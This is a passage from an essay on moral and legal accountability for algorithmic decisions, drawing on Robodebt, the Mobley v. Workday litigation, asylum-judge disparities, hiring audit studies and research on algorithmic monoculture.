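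What counts as reasonable care is disputed. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses Simpson and Müller's comparison of AI with bridges. A bridge sometimes collapses even though its engineers took every reasonable precaution, and society accepts that nobody is culpable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this comes close to begging the question, which is whether people can set such standards for AI as they do for bridges. They are right that the standards for AI are not yet settled, but that uncertainty doesn't excuse someone who took no care at all.

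The argument from error rates is also weaker for selection than for diagnosis, since employers never see rejected applicants work. They could get a rough error rate by interviewing a random sample of the people the software ranked low. An employer that skips these interviews is choosing not to know the error rate it would otherwise have to answer for.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be divided into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". Problems of knowledge and problems of control can occur separately. If a hospital keeps no record of which version of its software read a scan, somebody may be at fault for a missed tumour without anyone being able to find out who. If it expects its head of radiology to answer for software that only the vendor can adjust, everybody knows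 whom to ask, but she can't fix the problem. Better records would help the patient in the first case, but they wouldn't give the head of radiology any control over the software.

### Volunteers and tragic choices

Others accept that there are responsibility gaps and look for someone to fill them. Nyholm and Lang argue that the people involved in "black box" healthcare AI should voluntarily take on some responsibility for harms they aren't strictly to blame for. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener also thinks people can close a gap by choosing to take responsibility.

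If a child breaks a neighbour's window, her parents may apologise and pay for it even if they supervised her properly. A hospital could likewise apologise and pay for a wrong diagnosis when nobody was at fault. This would give the patient much of what she wants. It wouldn't give her anyone to blame, but nobody should be blamed for a mistake that was nobody's fault.

The people most reluctant to answer for mistakes won't volunteer to do so. A chief executive can also announce that he takes full responsibility, then keep his job and his bonus and give the victims nothing. A commitment to take responsibility is worth more if the institution makes it before anything goes wrong and states what it will do, as when a developer accepts liability for its software's diagnoses. It is worth still more if someone else can enforce it, although it is then no longer entirely voluntary.

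The philosopher John Danaher argues that some gaps in responsibility are welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option wrongs somebody. A doctor with one intensive care bed and two patients who have equal claims to it may feel guilty for years about the one she turned away. Letting software choose would spare her that guilt.

Her relief would be a benefit, but it only requires that nobody blame her for the outcome. The hospital could still answer for the rule the software followed and for having only one bed. Few of the mistakes people complain about are tragic in this sense. Rejecting a good applicant because the software couldn't read the CV doesn't spare anyone a painful dilemma. Making such decisions painless could even be harmful, since a manager who never faces the people he turns away has less reason to wonder whether he is right to do so.

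### Four excuses from the 1990s

People can often foresee an algorithm's mistakes, but it is still hard to find anybody who will answer for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four barriers to accountability that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified a decade before Matthias wrote. All four can arise with software that doesn't learn. Suppose a hospital's software drops the last page of long referral letters, and a patient's heart condition goes undiagnosed because the GP described her chest pain on that page.

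Nissenbaum calls one barrier the problem of *many hands*. We usually blame a person whose faulty action caused the harm. With computers, the person at fault is often not the person who caused the harm. The careless programmer never treated the patient, and the doctor who sent her home had no reason to think a page was missing. The fault may also lie in code somebody wrote years earlier for another product.

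Bugs are another barrier to accountability. Everyone expects complex software to have some, and there are no clear standards of negligence for programmers, so the company can present its mistake as unavoidable. The word "bug" itself encourages this view. Gotterbarn, also cited in the encyclopedia, points out that people say "computer error" when they could say "programmer error".

The hospital might then blame the computer. This is tempting because the software was the immediate cause of the harm and does a job that a responsible person used to do. Once people blame the computer, they may see no need to ask who tested it.

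The last barrier is *ownership without liability*. The company claims all the rights of owning the software but uses its licence terms to disclaim responsibility for what the software does.

These excuses have little moral force. Several people can be responsible for one harm, and one person's share doesn't cancel another's. The fact that a product will have some bugs doesn't excuse a bug that an afternoon's testing would have found. Nissenbaum recommends presuming that somebody is accountable unless careful investigation shows that the failure was nobody's fault. She also wants to keep accountability separate from the duty to compensate. This is sensible, because a company that pays the patient quickly and quietly may never have to find out why the page disappeared.

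### Four kinds of gap

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think Matthias described only one of four responsibility gaps. They trace the gaps to organisations, laws and commercial pressures as well as to learning machines.

A *culpability gap* arises when people contribute to a harm but each has a legitimate excuse. For instance, a vendor updates its mammogram software using scans from several countries, one hospital's scanner labels its images in an unusual way, and the updated software begins to miss tumours there. If nobody could reasonably have predicted the combination, nobody deserves blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can count on such excuses will have less incentive to be careful, and that victims may go without compensation or blame a scapegoat.

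In a *moral accountability gap*, people can't explain their own actions to others. An example is a doctor who relies on diagnostic software and can't tell a patient the reasons for her diagnosis. The gap can exist even when the doctor has done nothing wrong and the diagnosis is correct. Giubilini suggests in *It is not about AI, it is about humans* that we can learn from discussions of gaps in medical AI about the obligations health professionals had before AI. A doctor who explained her diagnoses badly without any software would leave her patients in much the same position.

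A *public accountability gap* arises when citizens can't get an explanation from a public body. Suppose a city council uses a vendor's software to rank job applicants, and a councillor asks why so few older applicants reach an interview. The head of recruitment doesn't know, and the vendor says the method is a trade secret. Officials used to exercise discretion face to face, but software moves much of it to programmers and data analysts, who may work for a private company and whose work outsiders rarely see.

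The *active responsibility gap* arises before any harm occurs, when people who build or use a system do not realise that they have a duty to prevent harm, or lack the skill or motivation to fulfil it. For example, an engineer at a recruitment software firm might believe that her job is to make the ranking fast and that the customer is responsible for checking whether it disadvantages disabled applicants, while the customer might believe that the engineer has already checked.

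The distinctions are useful mainly because a remedy for one gap can leave the others open. Strict liability would compensate the woman whose tumour the software missed, but wouldn't help a doctor explain a diagnosis. Perfectly explainable software wouldn't help a councillor if the vendor refused to share the explanation. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call it "solutionism" to expect a new technique or law to be enough.

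### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt, which did not involve machine learning, to look for people who had been overpaid benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods, often a whole year. When those figures didn't match the benefit records and the person did not supply evidence such as old payslips, the system averaged the income over the period and treated the result as what the person had earned each fortnight.

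Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefits with no income. She reports everything correctly. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 of earnings in every fortnight she was on benefits. At the invented rates used here, the full payment is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150.

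| | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$600 | A$175 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$7,800 | A$2,275 |

She received A$7,800, so the government demands that she repay A$5,525 that she doesn't owe.

Anyone who understood the method could have predicted this, because averaging works for people whose earnings never change, but many people claim benefits because their earnings have changed. The Federal Court judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021 said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

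A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 and held people responsible by name. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this kind of averaging was inconsistent with social security law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet the next year omitted the warning. Holmes found that Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. She found that Kathryn Campbell, who ran the department operating the scheme, did nothing of substance after learning of information that exposed its illegality. She also found that another minister, Alan Tudge, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. Morrison and Tudge rejected the findings against them. In a sealed chapter, Holmes recommended referring some individuals for civil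 action or criminal prosecution.

By Holmes's account, then, there was no culpability gap, but for years nobody had to answer. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal. The tribunal didn't publish its decisions at that level, and each decision settled only the case before it, so the department kept sending demands to everybody else. The people who appealed had used their right to contest an automated decision, and a human had agreed with them, but the scheme continued.

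The failure was institutional, though the technology made it much larger. Clerks dividing annual incomes by 26 would have produced the same false debts, but more slowly, and some of them might have objected. Staff had previously done more to check the records, for instance by contacting employers. Automation let the government drop much of that work and pursue far more people, who had to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years before.

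### Agency laundering

The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call one way of avoiding blame *agency laundering*. Somebody who is responsible for a decision hands it to a technology, presents the technology as neutral or reliable, and uses it to avoid answering for the decision. This hides who made the decision, much as money laundering hides where money came from. Moor's company spokesman does this when he announces that the computer has decided on a 20 per cent layoff, even though the managers chose both the number and the rule.

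Responsibility laundering differs from a responsibility gap because someone is responsible but hard to identify. A real gap might require a compensation fund or someone to accept responsibility voluntarily, whereas the response to laundering should be to look for the person who chose the system. A firm that benefits from laundering has a motive to call it a gap.

One way to tell the two apart is to imagine a clerk following the same rule by hand. If a clerk had averaged the woman's income and sent her a bill, she would have blamed the officials who told the clerk to do it. They are equally to blame when they give the instruction to a programmer. The test is less helpful for a model that has learned its own rule, since there may be no instruction to trace. But somebody still chose to deploy the model and decided how much to find out about it first.

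An organization can use an algorithm to make decisions without laundering responsibility. A hospital that has software read scans isn't concealing its own part if it tells patients which software it uses, how often the software errs and whom to complain to.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley's lawsuit against Workday tests whether a vendor can be held legally responsible when it says its customers make the decisions. Mobley is Black and over forty, and he has anxiety and depression. He says employers using Workday's platform rejected him more than 100 times, once for a job that matched the one he was already doing as a contractor.

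American employment discrimination law applies to employers and employment agencies, and a software vendor doesn't look much like either. The court found the plaintiff's first complaint against Workday inadequate, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. After he amended it, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in July 2024 that he could proceed with the claim that Workday acted as the employers' agent. She relied on the wording of the statutes, which define an employer to include "any agent" of one. On her reading, a vendor's status as an agent depends on the function the employer hands over, such as rejecting applicants, and not on whether a person or a program carries it out. She cited an earlier case in which a court held a benefits administrator liable for using mortality tables that led to higher payments for men. She wrote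 that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer a program that did the same calculations.

Workday pointed to a ruling that individual supervisors are not liable as agents. Lin replied that employers have tight control over their supervisors, so holding the employer liable is enough to correct them, but nobody had alleged that employers control Workday in the same way. She rejected the claim that Workday is an employment agency, because it doesn't find candidates for employers. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, since knowing that a tool has a discriminatory effect is not the same as intending it. The claims of disparate impact, which need no proof of intent, survived.

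On 16 May 2025 Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age discrimination claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people who have applied through Workday since September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". Workday said that it makes no recommendations, and that the group might number hundreds of millions. Lin answered that a group of that size would only show that the alleged discrimination was widespread, and was no reason not to notify people. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the legal standard at this stage is low, and Lin did not rule on whether Workday had discriminated.

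Private lawsuits matter more here because the federal government has withdrawn from this kind of enforcement. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, the federal employment regulator had supported Mobley earlier in the case. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the regulator to stop using disparate impact in enforcement.

Lin ruled on 22 June 2026 that claims under California's discrimination law could go ahead, because the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that she also rejected Workday's argument that its liability must depend on its customers' liability. Under California law, an agent is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf.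 This is a good answer to the problem of many hands, since an applicant can hold the vendor to account without first proving a case against an employer. Lin also let one plaintiff, a cancer survivor with asthma, argue that the tools screened her out using signs of illness such as medical leave. But she struck out the theory that Workday is liable as an employer because it uses the same procedures to hire its own staff. In July she refused to let Workday appeal early against a separate ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law.

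These rulings concern what the plaintiffs may try to prove. The plaintiffs still have to show that Workday's tools assessed them, that the tools disadvantaged older, Black or disabled applicants, and that Workday was acting as the employers' agent. Workday denies the allegations and told HR Dive that its tools don't use protected traits.

Mobley's run of rejections is weaker evidence of discrimination than it may seem. If a typical applicant has a 2 per cent chance of an interview each time, and the applications are independent, the chance of 100 rejections in a row is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13 per cent. Among 1,000 people who each applied for 100 jobs, about 130 would get no interviews even if there were no discrimination. If the usual chance of an interview were 5 per cent, only about six would get none. Lin let the case continue because of the number of rejections, their timing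 and the alleged bias in the training data, taken together. To win, the plaintiffs will need to compare how the tools treated large numbers of similarly qualified applicants of different ages, races and states of health.

Workday has data from testing its tools for bias, but the plaintiffs can't see it. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports a June 2026 ruling that attorney-client privilege protects the data. The privilege may be justified, since companies might test less if they had to give the results to people suing them. But it also lets a vendor advertise its testing while the court can't see what the tests found.

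On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored them, and that two different companies built the three disputed features, which each customer switches on and configures for itself. If that is right, an applicant may be unable to tell whether the software assessed her, let alone whether it treated her unfairly. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the hearing date as 9 March 2027. If Workday succeeds, each member would have to pursue the age claim alone, and few people would pay a lawyer to find out why software ranked them low for a customer service job.

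## Are human decision-makers easier to hold to account?

Accountability requires somebody who can explain a decision and face consequences for it. If a recruiter had rejected Mobley, a lawyer could have questioned her under oath, but she might not have been able to explain her decision. She may have read hundreds of CVs that week and written nothing down about his. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) cites an eye-tracking study in which hiring managers spent an average of six seconds on each CV. A manager who says she chose the people who seemed like good workers may have no more detailed reason to give.

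A decision-maker may also be honest but mistaken. Kleinberg and colleagues describe a 1974 experiment in which white students interviewed Black and white people who were secretly working with the researchers. The students sat closer to the white interviewees and spent more time with them. In a follow-up, interviewers treated some people as the students had treated the white interviewees, and others as they had treated the Black ones. Observers thought the second group gave worse answers. So an interviewer could truthfully say that a Black applicant had interviewed badly without realising that her own behaviour was part of the reason, and cross-examining her wouldn't reveal it.

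### Asylum decisions

When many officials decide similar cases, comparing their records can reveal problems that none of them would admit to or notice. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed about 140,000 asylum decisions made by 225 American immigration judges between 2000 and 2004. Courts generally assign cases without regard to their merits, so judges in the same building should see similar applicants. The table gives the asylum grant rates of two judges at each of the four largest courts.

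| Court and applicants | A strict judge | A lenient judge | Court average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, Colombians | 5% | 88% | 30% |
| New York, Albanians | 5% | 96% | 67% |
| San Francisco, Indians | 3% | 84% | 52% |
| Los Angeles, Chinese | 9% | 81% | 36% |

If the two Miami judges saw similar applicants, at least 83 in every 100 Colombians would have received a different answer from the other judge. Grant rates also varied with judges' sex and work history, which have no bearing on whether an applicant faces persecution. Female judges granted asylum in 53.8 per cent of cases and male judges in 37.3 per cent. Judges who had worked for the immigration enforcement agencies for more than ten years granted it in 31.3 per cent of cases, compared with 48.2 per cent for judges who had never worked there.

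The figures don't show which judges were right. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues point out that an unusually lenient judge may be the fair one, and they oppose disciplining judges for unusual grant rates alone. They also reject quotas, which would be a poor remedy anyway, since two judges could each grant 40 of 100 cases and still choose different people. In *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, from Washington University in St. Louis, the immigration law scholar Stephen Legomsky also cautions against drastic responses.

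Appeals became a weaker check on this inconsistency in 2002, when Attorney General John Ashcroft let single members of the Board of Immigration Appeals decide most cases and the Board began to uphold asylum refusals without giving reasons. Ashcroft also told the Board to clear a backlog of 55,000 cases in 180 days. The campaign group Human Rights First calculated that each member would have to decide a case every 15 minutes. Asylum applicants won 37 per cent of their appeals in the 2001 fiscal year and 11 per cent in 2005. A federal court could review the Board's decision, but it had to accept the findings of fact unless any reasonable adjudicator would have been "compelled to conclude to the contrary". A judge could therefore make a poor decision without anyone examining it closely.

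Ramji-Nogales and colleagues could not compare individual Board members because the Board kept no statistics on who had decided which case. Applicants can't normally sue a judge over a bad decision, because American judges are generally immune from claims for damages over their rulings. This immunity protects their independence but removes one possible consequence of deciding badly. When Ashcroft reduced the Board's size, the members he removed were those who most disagreed with him ideologically. That gave the remaining members reason to worry about his opinion of them without giving them any extra reason to get cases right.

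### 83,000 fictitious job applications

Employers' decisions are harder to study than judges' because outsiders rarely see the applications. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) therefore wrote the applications themselves. They sent more than 83,000 to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest American companies, covering up to 125 jobs in different counties at each company. Each job received four pairs of applications, and in each pair the researchers randomly assigned a distinctively Black name to one and a distinctively white name to the other.

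Employers contacted about 24 per cent of the fictitious applicants within 30 days. A Black name reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The gap varied widely between companies, and the worst fifth were responsible for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black names, of which about one would be expected to be a false positive. They found no average gap between men and women, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. Applicants whose graduation dates implied that they were over 40 were 0.6 percentage points less likely to be contacted.

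Some of these companies may have used software to screen applications. The researchers think algorithms are unlikely to explain the differences between companies, because the gaps were similar whichever outside firm ran the hiring website. Software could still have contributed to the overall gap. Companies that called applicants back from a central phone number had much smaller gaps, which suggests that how a company organises its recruiters affects the size of its gap.

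The experiment is excellent evidence about companies but almost useless to an individual applicant. About 23 out of 100 applicants with Black names heard from an employer, compared with about 25 out of 100 with white names. If a Black name never helped anybody, about two of the 77 who heard nothing would have been contacted if they had had white names, but nobody can tell which two. Kline and colleagues say it is unclear whether such evidence would win a lawsuit, though it could help regulators decide whom to investigate. American courts have sometimes required more than statistical evidence. In *McCleskey v. Kemp*, a Black man sentenced to death for killing a white police officer showed that death sentences were more common when the offender was Black and the victim white. The Supreme Court rejected his challenge because he had not proved discrimination in his own case.

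### How to question an algorithm

Kleinberg and colleagues, who include three of the researchers behind the New York bail study and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, argue that algorithms could make discrimination easier to prove. They accept that nobody can work out what a complex model will do by reading its code, but say an investigator can instead run the model as often as she likes and examine the data and instructions that produced it.

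Suppose a firm uses a model to shortlist security guards, and few older applicants get through. An investigator can take 1,000 past applications from people under 40, change only the date of birth so that each applicant is 55, and rerun the model. If it now rejects 45 people it had shortlisted, she has shown that being 55 would have been enough to get each of them rejected. This is evidence about individual decisions, which 83,000 fictitious applications couldn't provide.

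Even if nothing changes, the model may still put older applicants at a disadvantage. It may never have seen a date of birth but may mark down anyone with more than 30 years' experience, which affects older people almost exclusively. So the investigator should also change the length of experience, the graduation date and anything else that correlates with age. If experience affects the result, the firm may still be able to justify using it by showing that it predicts how well guards do the job.

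The investigator next inspects the *training target*, the outcome that the designers trained the model to predict. The designers had to define a good guard, which a recruiter may never have done. If they chose managers' ratings, the model may have learned the managers' prejudices. If the firm says it chose attendance because it values attendance most, the investigator can check whether its old appraisals ever mention it. She can also train a new model on the same data with a different target. Suppose older applicants make up 10 per cent of the shortlist when the model predicts length of service, and 25 per cent when it predicts how well guards handle incidents. Much of the gap then comes from the choice of target, which somebody made and can be asked to defend. The same method can show how much predicted performance the firm would lose by shortlisting more older people, which makes it harder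 to defend a discriminatory rule with vague appeals to business needs.

Finally, the investigator can *compare error rates*. Suppose the firm gives a practical test to a random sample of all its applicants, including those the model rejected, and 100 younger and 100 older people pass. If the model had shortlisted 60 of those younger people and 40 of the older ones, its sensitivity is 60 per cent for younger applicants and 40 per cent for older ones. Without a random sample, the selective labels problem returns.

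The last step can also be applied to people. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that would flag either a recruiter or an algorithm for favouring one group over similarly qualified members of another, intended or not. Such comparisons need care. A common test of discrimination checks whether decisions turn out equally well for each group, for example whether police searches find contraband equally often. *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2025) reports that, on data from California police stops, the standard version of this test suggested discrimination against white people in a third of the large police agencies, which was so unexpected that it cast doubt on the test's other results. A version that also accounted for how often police made each decision found consistent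 discrimination against racial minorities.

Nobody can take the first two steps with a manager. If a lawyer asks her whether she would have shortlisted the same man at 35, she can only guess, because she can't forget his application and read it afresh with a different date of birth. Nobody can retrain her from scratch with a better idea of what makes a good guard, either.

These steps don't work equally well on every algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues had in mind models that designers train on a fixed set of past cases to predict a stated outcome. An employer who asks a large language model for the best 20 applicants hasn't stated an outcome, and can't inspect most of the text the model learned from. The employer can still change an applicant's date of birth and ask again, but because the answers vary, they would have to repeat the test many times.

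### Who gets to run the test?

All this requires access to the model. Kleinberg and colleagues say that the benefits will come only if the law requires firms to store all the components of an algorithm, including its training data, and make them available for examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

Researchers have made the most progress in testing models that anyone can use. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites two studies from 2024 that tested language models on hiring. One found many of the same race and gender disparities that earlier hiring algorithms had shown, and the other found that changing only the name on an application affected the decision. These results show that outsiders can test a model by rerunning it with a detail changed, but not how a particular employer's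 software treats its applicants.

Testing software that employers have already installed is harder. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) presents a tool that would sit beside an employer's recruitment system and check individual decisions. It cites earlier research that found vendors' own evidence of fairness limited and hard to compare. A tool like this helps only if the employer agrees to install it or a court or regulator requires it. Even a willing employer may not control the whole system when several firms have supplied parts of it, a problem that *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) addresses. Vendors may also be able to keep their own test results from plaintiffs, as Workday has.

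According to *Pramana* (2026), a paper on how to verify what AI systems do, New York City does require employers to commission an independent audit of automated hiring tools every year, publish a summary, and tell candidates about the tool ten business days in advance. But the audit only has to compare how often the tool selects people from different groups. Suppose 40 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women could do a job, and a tool shortlists 30 capable people from each group. The selection rates are equal, but the tool has found three quarters of the capable men and only half of the capable women. Unequal rates, in turn, can suggest bias where there is none, if one group happens to be better qualified. Mills, reporting on the Workday case, writes that fines can reach $1,500 a day per violation, but that a state audit in December 2025 found fault with the city's enforcement.

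A person can't avoid scrutiny by claiming trade secrecy the way a software vendor can. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) points out that plaintiffs can examine human decision-makers through affidavits, testimony and tests for bias, although this almost certainly costs more than examining a model. A recruiter may contradict herself, or a colleague may remember what she said about older applicants. She may also refuse to apply a rule she thinks is unfair. Unlike software, she may feel guilty about a decision and reopen the case before anyone complains.

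These are real advantages, but an employer that uses an algorithm still has people to question, including whoever chose the product. If investigators can get access, they can test the model as well as cross-examine the people who built it, whereas they can only cross-examine an ordinary manager. If the vendor refuses access and the employer doesn't know how the product works, investigators may be unable to test the model or question anyone who understands it.

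### Explanation, detection, sanction and repair

Neither humans nor algorithms are easier to hold to account in every respect. Explaining a decision involves showing what made the difference to it and justifying the standard behind it. An algorithm that investigators can rerun gives better evidence of what made the difference, and a simple points formula can show it exactly. A recruiter's account of her own choice deserves less trust than it usually gets. But people are better at justifying the standard, because they can respond when an applicant says, for example, that length of service is a silly way to choose guards.

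*Detection* is the algorithm's greatest advantage, but only if somebody has kept the records and the vendor lets an independent investigator use them. Without that access, outsiders can still send fictitious applications, but these test the employer as a whole, much as they would if recruiters made every decision.

*Sanction* only works on people and organisations. A manager who could lose a bonus or a job may be more careful. Replacing her with software needn't reduce this pressure if the law holds the employer or vendor liable, but it may reduce public anger. *Understanding the Impact of Algorithmic Discrimination on Unethical Consumer Behavior* cites research in which people were less angry about sexist hiring decisions made by an AI than about those made by a human resources expert. A firm that uses an AI might face fewer complaints for the same discrimination. Human decision-makers don't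 always face sanctions either, as the asylum judges show, so this advantage depends on someone having the power and the will to impose them.

The best way to *repair* wrong decisions depends partly on whether they affect one person or thousands. Huq's example of Catherine Taylor, whom an automated check wrongly barred from housing assistance, shows the value of an official who can notice something odd and correct it. But if the firm in the security guard example corrects its model, it can rerun every stored application and find people it should have shortlisted. For the Colombians whom the strict Miami judge refused, another judge would have to hear each case again, and would bring different inclinations to it.

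## What changes when one system decides for everyone?

Inconsistency between human deciders has one advantage for the people they reject. A job applicant rejected by one recruiter can apply elsewhere, and the next recruiter may decide differently. Suppose ten employers each reject half of the same applicants, independently of one another. The chance that all ten reject a given person is 0.5 to the power of 10, or about 0.1 per cent. If all ten use the same system with the same cut-off, that chance rises to 50 per cent, because they all reject the same half.

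Each employer's records would look the same in both cases. An auditor who checked only one employer would find a system that rejects half of its applicants. To see the difference, the auditor would have to follow applicants from one employer to the next.

Researchers use the term *algorithmic monoculture* when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or on similar ones. The comparison is with farming, where one disease can destroy a whole harvest if every field contains the same crop. Real employers' decisions fall somewhere between identical and unrelated, since even recruiters who work independently will agree that some applicants are unsuitable.

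### Purple shoelaces

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman imagine a manager who interviews only people wearing purple shoelaces. The rule is arbitrary because it doesn't help the manager find good staff, but Creel and Hellman argue that it doesn't wrong the people it excludes. Choosing badly hurts the business, but applicants have no claim that the business pursue its own interests efficiently. Rejecting applicants for their race or breaking a promise about the criteria would wrong them, but because of the discrimination or the broken promise, not because the rule is arbitrary. Dawes, who thought that using a worse predictor cheats people, would disagree. Creel and Hellman's view is more convincing for a private employer than for a benefits office, which exists to serve the claimants it would misjudge.

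Creel and Hellman think the situation changes when many employers use the same arbitrary rule. Algorithms can pick up such rules by accident. If the few Williams College graduates in a model's training data all happened to be bad employees, the model may mark down everyone who went there. Those graduates can apply elsewhere if only one employer uses the model, but if most do, they lose access to much of the job market. Creel and Hellman argue that exclusion on this scale needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Even if a rule does predict good work, its benefit to employers may not justify keeping someone out of work altogether.

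They therefore propose breaking up the uniformity, which is easier than finding every arbitrary rule. Several models often predict equally well overall but misjudge different people. Of the ten best candidates among 1,000, one model might miss only Alice and another only Juan. If ten employers all use the model that misses Alice, her chance of being missed by all ten is 100 per cent. If each employer instead picks one of the two models at random for each application, that chance falls to about 0.1 per cent, and the employers' hiring is no worse on average.

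### The number of jobs stays the same

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that sharing an algorithm doesn't reduce the number of jobs. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will end up without one whichever algorithms the employers use. Rejection by one employer also doesn't entail rejection by all, because the first employer hires the candidate at the top of the shared list, the second hires the runner-up, and so on. In the opening example, employers who still had jobs to fill would have to lower their cut-off. A shared algorithm does change who goes without a job, but Hedden and Raghavan see no general reason to expect that leaving those people out is worse than leaving out the people a variety of algorithms would reject.

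Hedden and Raghavan are right about a single round of hiring. Over several years, though, a shared algorithm may keep rejecting the same people. They answer that any decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications and recent performance at work. But somebody without a job has no recent performance to show, and the gap in her CV may count against her. If the algorithm first rejected her for a bad reason, her time out of work may later become a good reason to reject her.

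The reply also holds only if the number of places is fixed. If every bank uses the same credit model, a borrower it wrongly rejects gets no loan, and nobody else necessarily gets one instead. In diagnosis, a patient who asks for a second opinion hopes the second doctor will make different mistakes from the first. If two doctors each miss 10 per cent of tumours, independently, together they miss only 1 per cent. But if two hospitals rely on the same software and it misses 10 per cent, the second opinion finds none of the tumours the first one missed.

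### How a better algorithm can produce worse hires

Monoculture can harm employers too. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) consider two firms that hire one person each, in a random order. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, at some levels of accuracy both firms do best to choose the algorithm, even though together they would hire better people if both used recruiters.

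An invented example shows how this can happen. A recruiter and an algorithm each rank two equally strong candidates and a weak one. The recruiter ranks the weak candidate first 20 per cent of the time, second 40 per cent and last 40 per cent. The algorithm ranks the weak candidate second 56 per cent of the time and last 44 per cent, but never first.

If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on the same list, and one of them hires the weak candidate 56 per cent of the time. If both use recruiters, the first firm hires the weak candidate 20 per cent of the time. In the other 80 per cent, the second firm's recruiter chooses between the weak candidate and the remaining strong one, and picks the weak one 40 per cent of the time, which adds 32 percentage points. The total is 52 per cent, so the two recruiters together do slightly better than the algorithm, although each is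 less accurate. When the algorithm ranks the weak candidate too high, the second firm relies on the same mistaken ranking, whereas a second recruiter might have corrected the mistake.

The firms may still choose the algorithm. The table gives one firm's chance of hiring the weak candidate, averaged over going first and going second.

| | Other firm uses a recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
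|---|---|---|
| This firm uses a recruiter | 26% | 30% |
| This firm uses the algorithm | 11% | 28% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it, and each ends up with a 28 per cent chance of a bad hire instead of 26 per cent.

The loss here is small, and both firms would gain by sharing the algorithm if it were accurate enough to rank the weak candidate second only 40 per cent of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets a limit on the possible loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single system can combine many opinions. In their simulations, averaging many algorithms' scores produced the best hires, closely followed by using separate algorithms, with an ordinary shared algorithm further behind.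 They doubt that anyone would pay to build all the algorithms needed for such an average. A candidate whom the average misjudged would also still have nowhere else to apply.

### Do different systems fail the same people?

How much of this happens depends on how often systems make the same mistakes. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring this by dividing the share of people whom every model fails by the share expected if the models failed independently. If two models each fail 10 per cent of people, both would fail 1 per cent by chance, so if both fail 3 per cent, the score is 3. Using credit and census records, they found that models trained on exactly the same data generally shared more failures than models trained on different samples of it. The effect was larger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only groups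 could miss it. Building on the same general-purpose model had mixed effects. In tests on photographs, models built this way shared fewer failures than models trained from scratch.

Four years later, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of about 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers that all used one vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position recommended those who played like the employer's existing staff. Among people who applied for four positions, 10 per cent got no recommendation. The models turned down about 42 per cent of applications, so independent decisions would have left roughly 3 per cent without one. Among those who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent got no recommendation, compared with about 0.02 per cent by the same rough calculation. Some of this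 gap may arise because people who find a job stop applying, but the researchers made a more careful comparison and also found more people rejected for every position than chance would produce.

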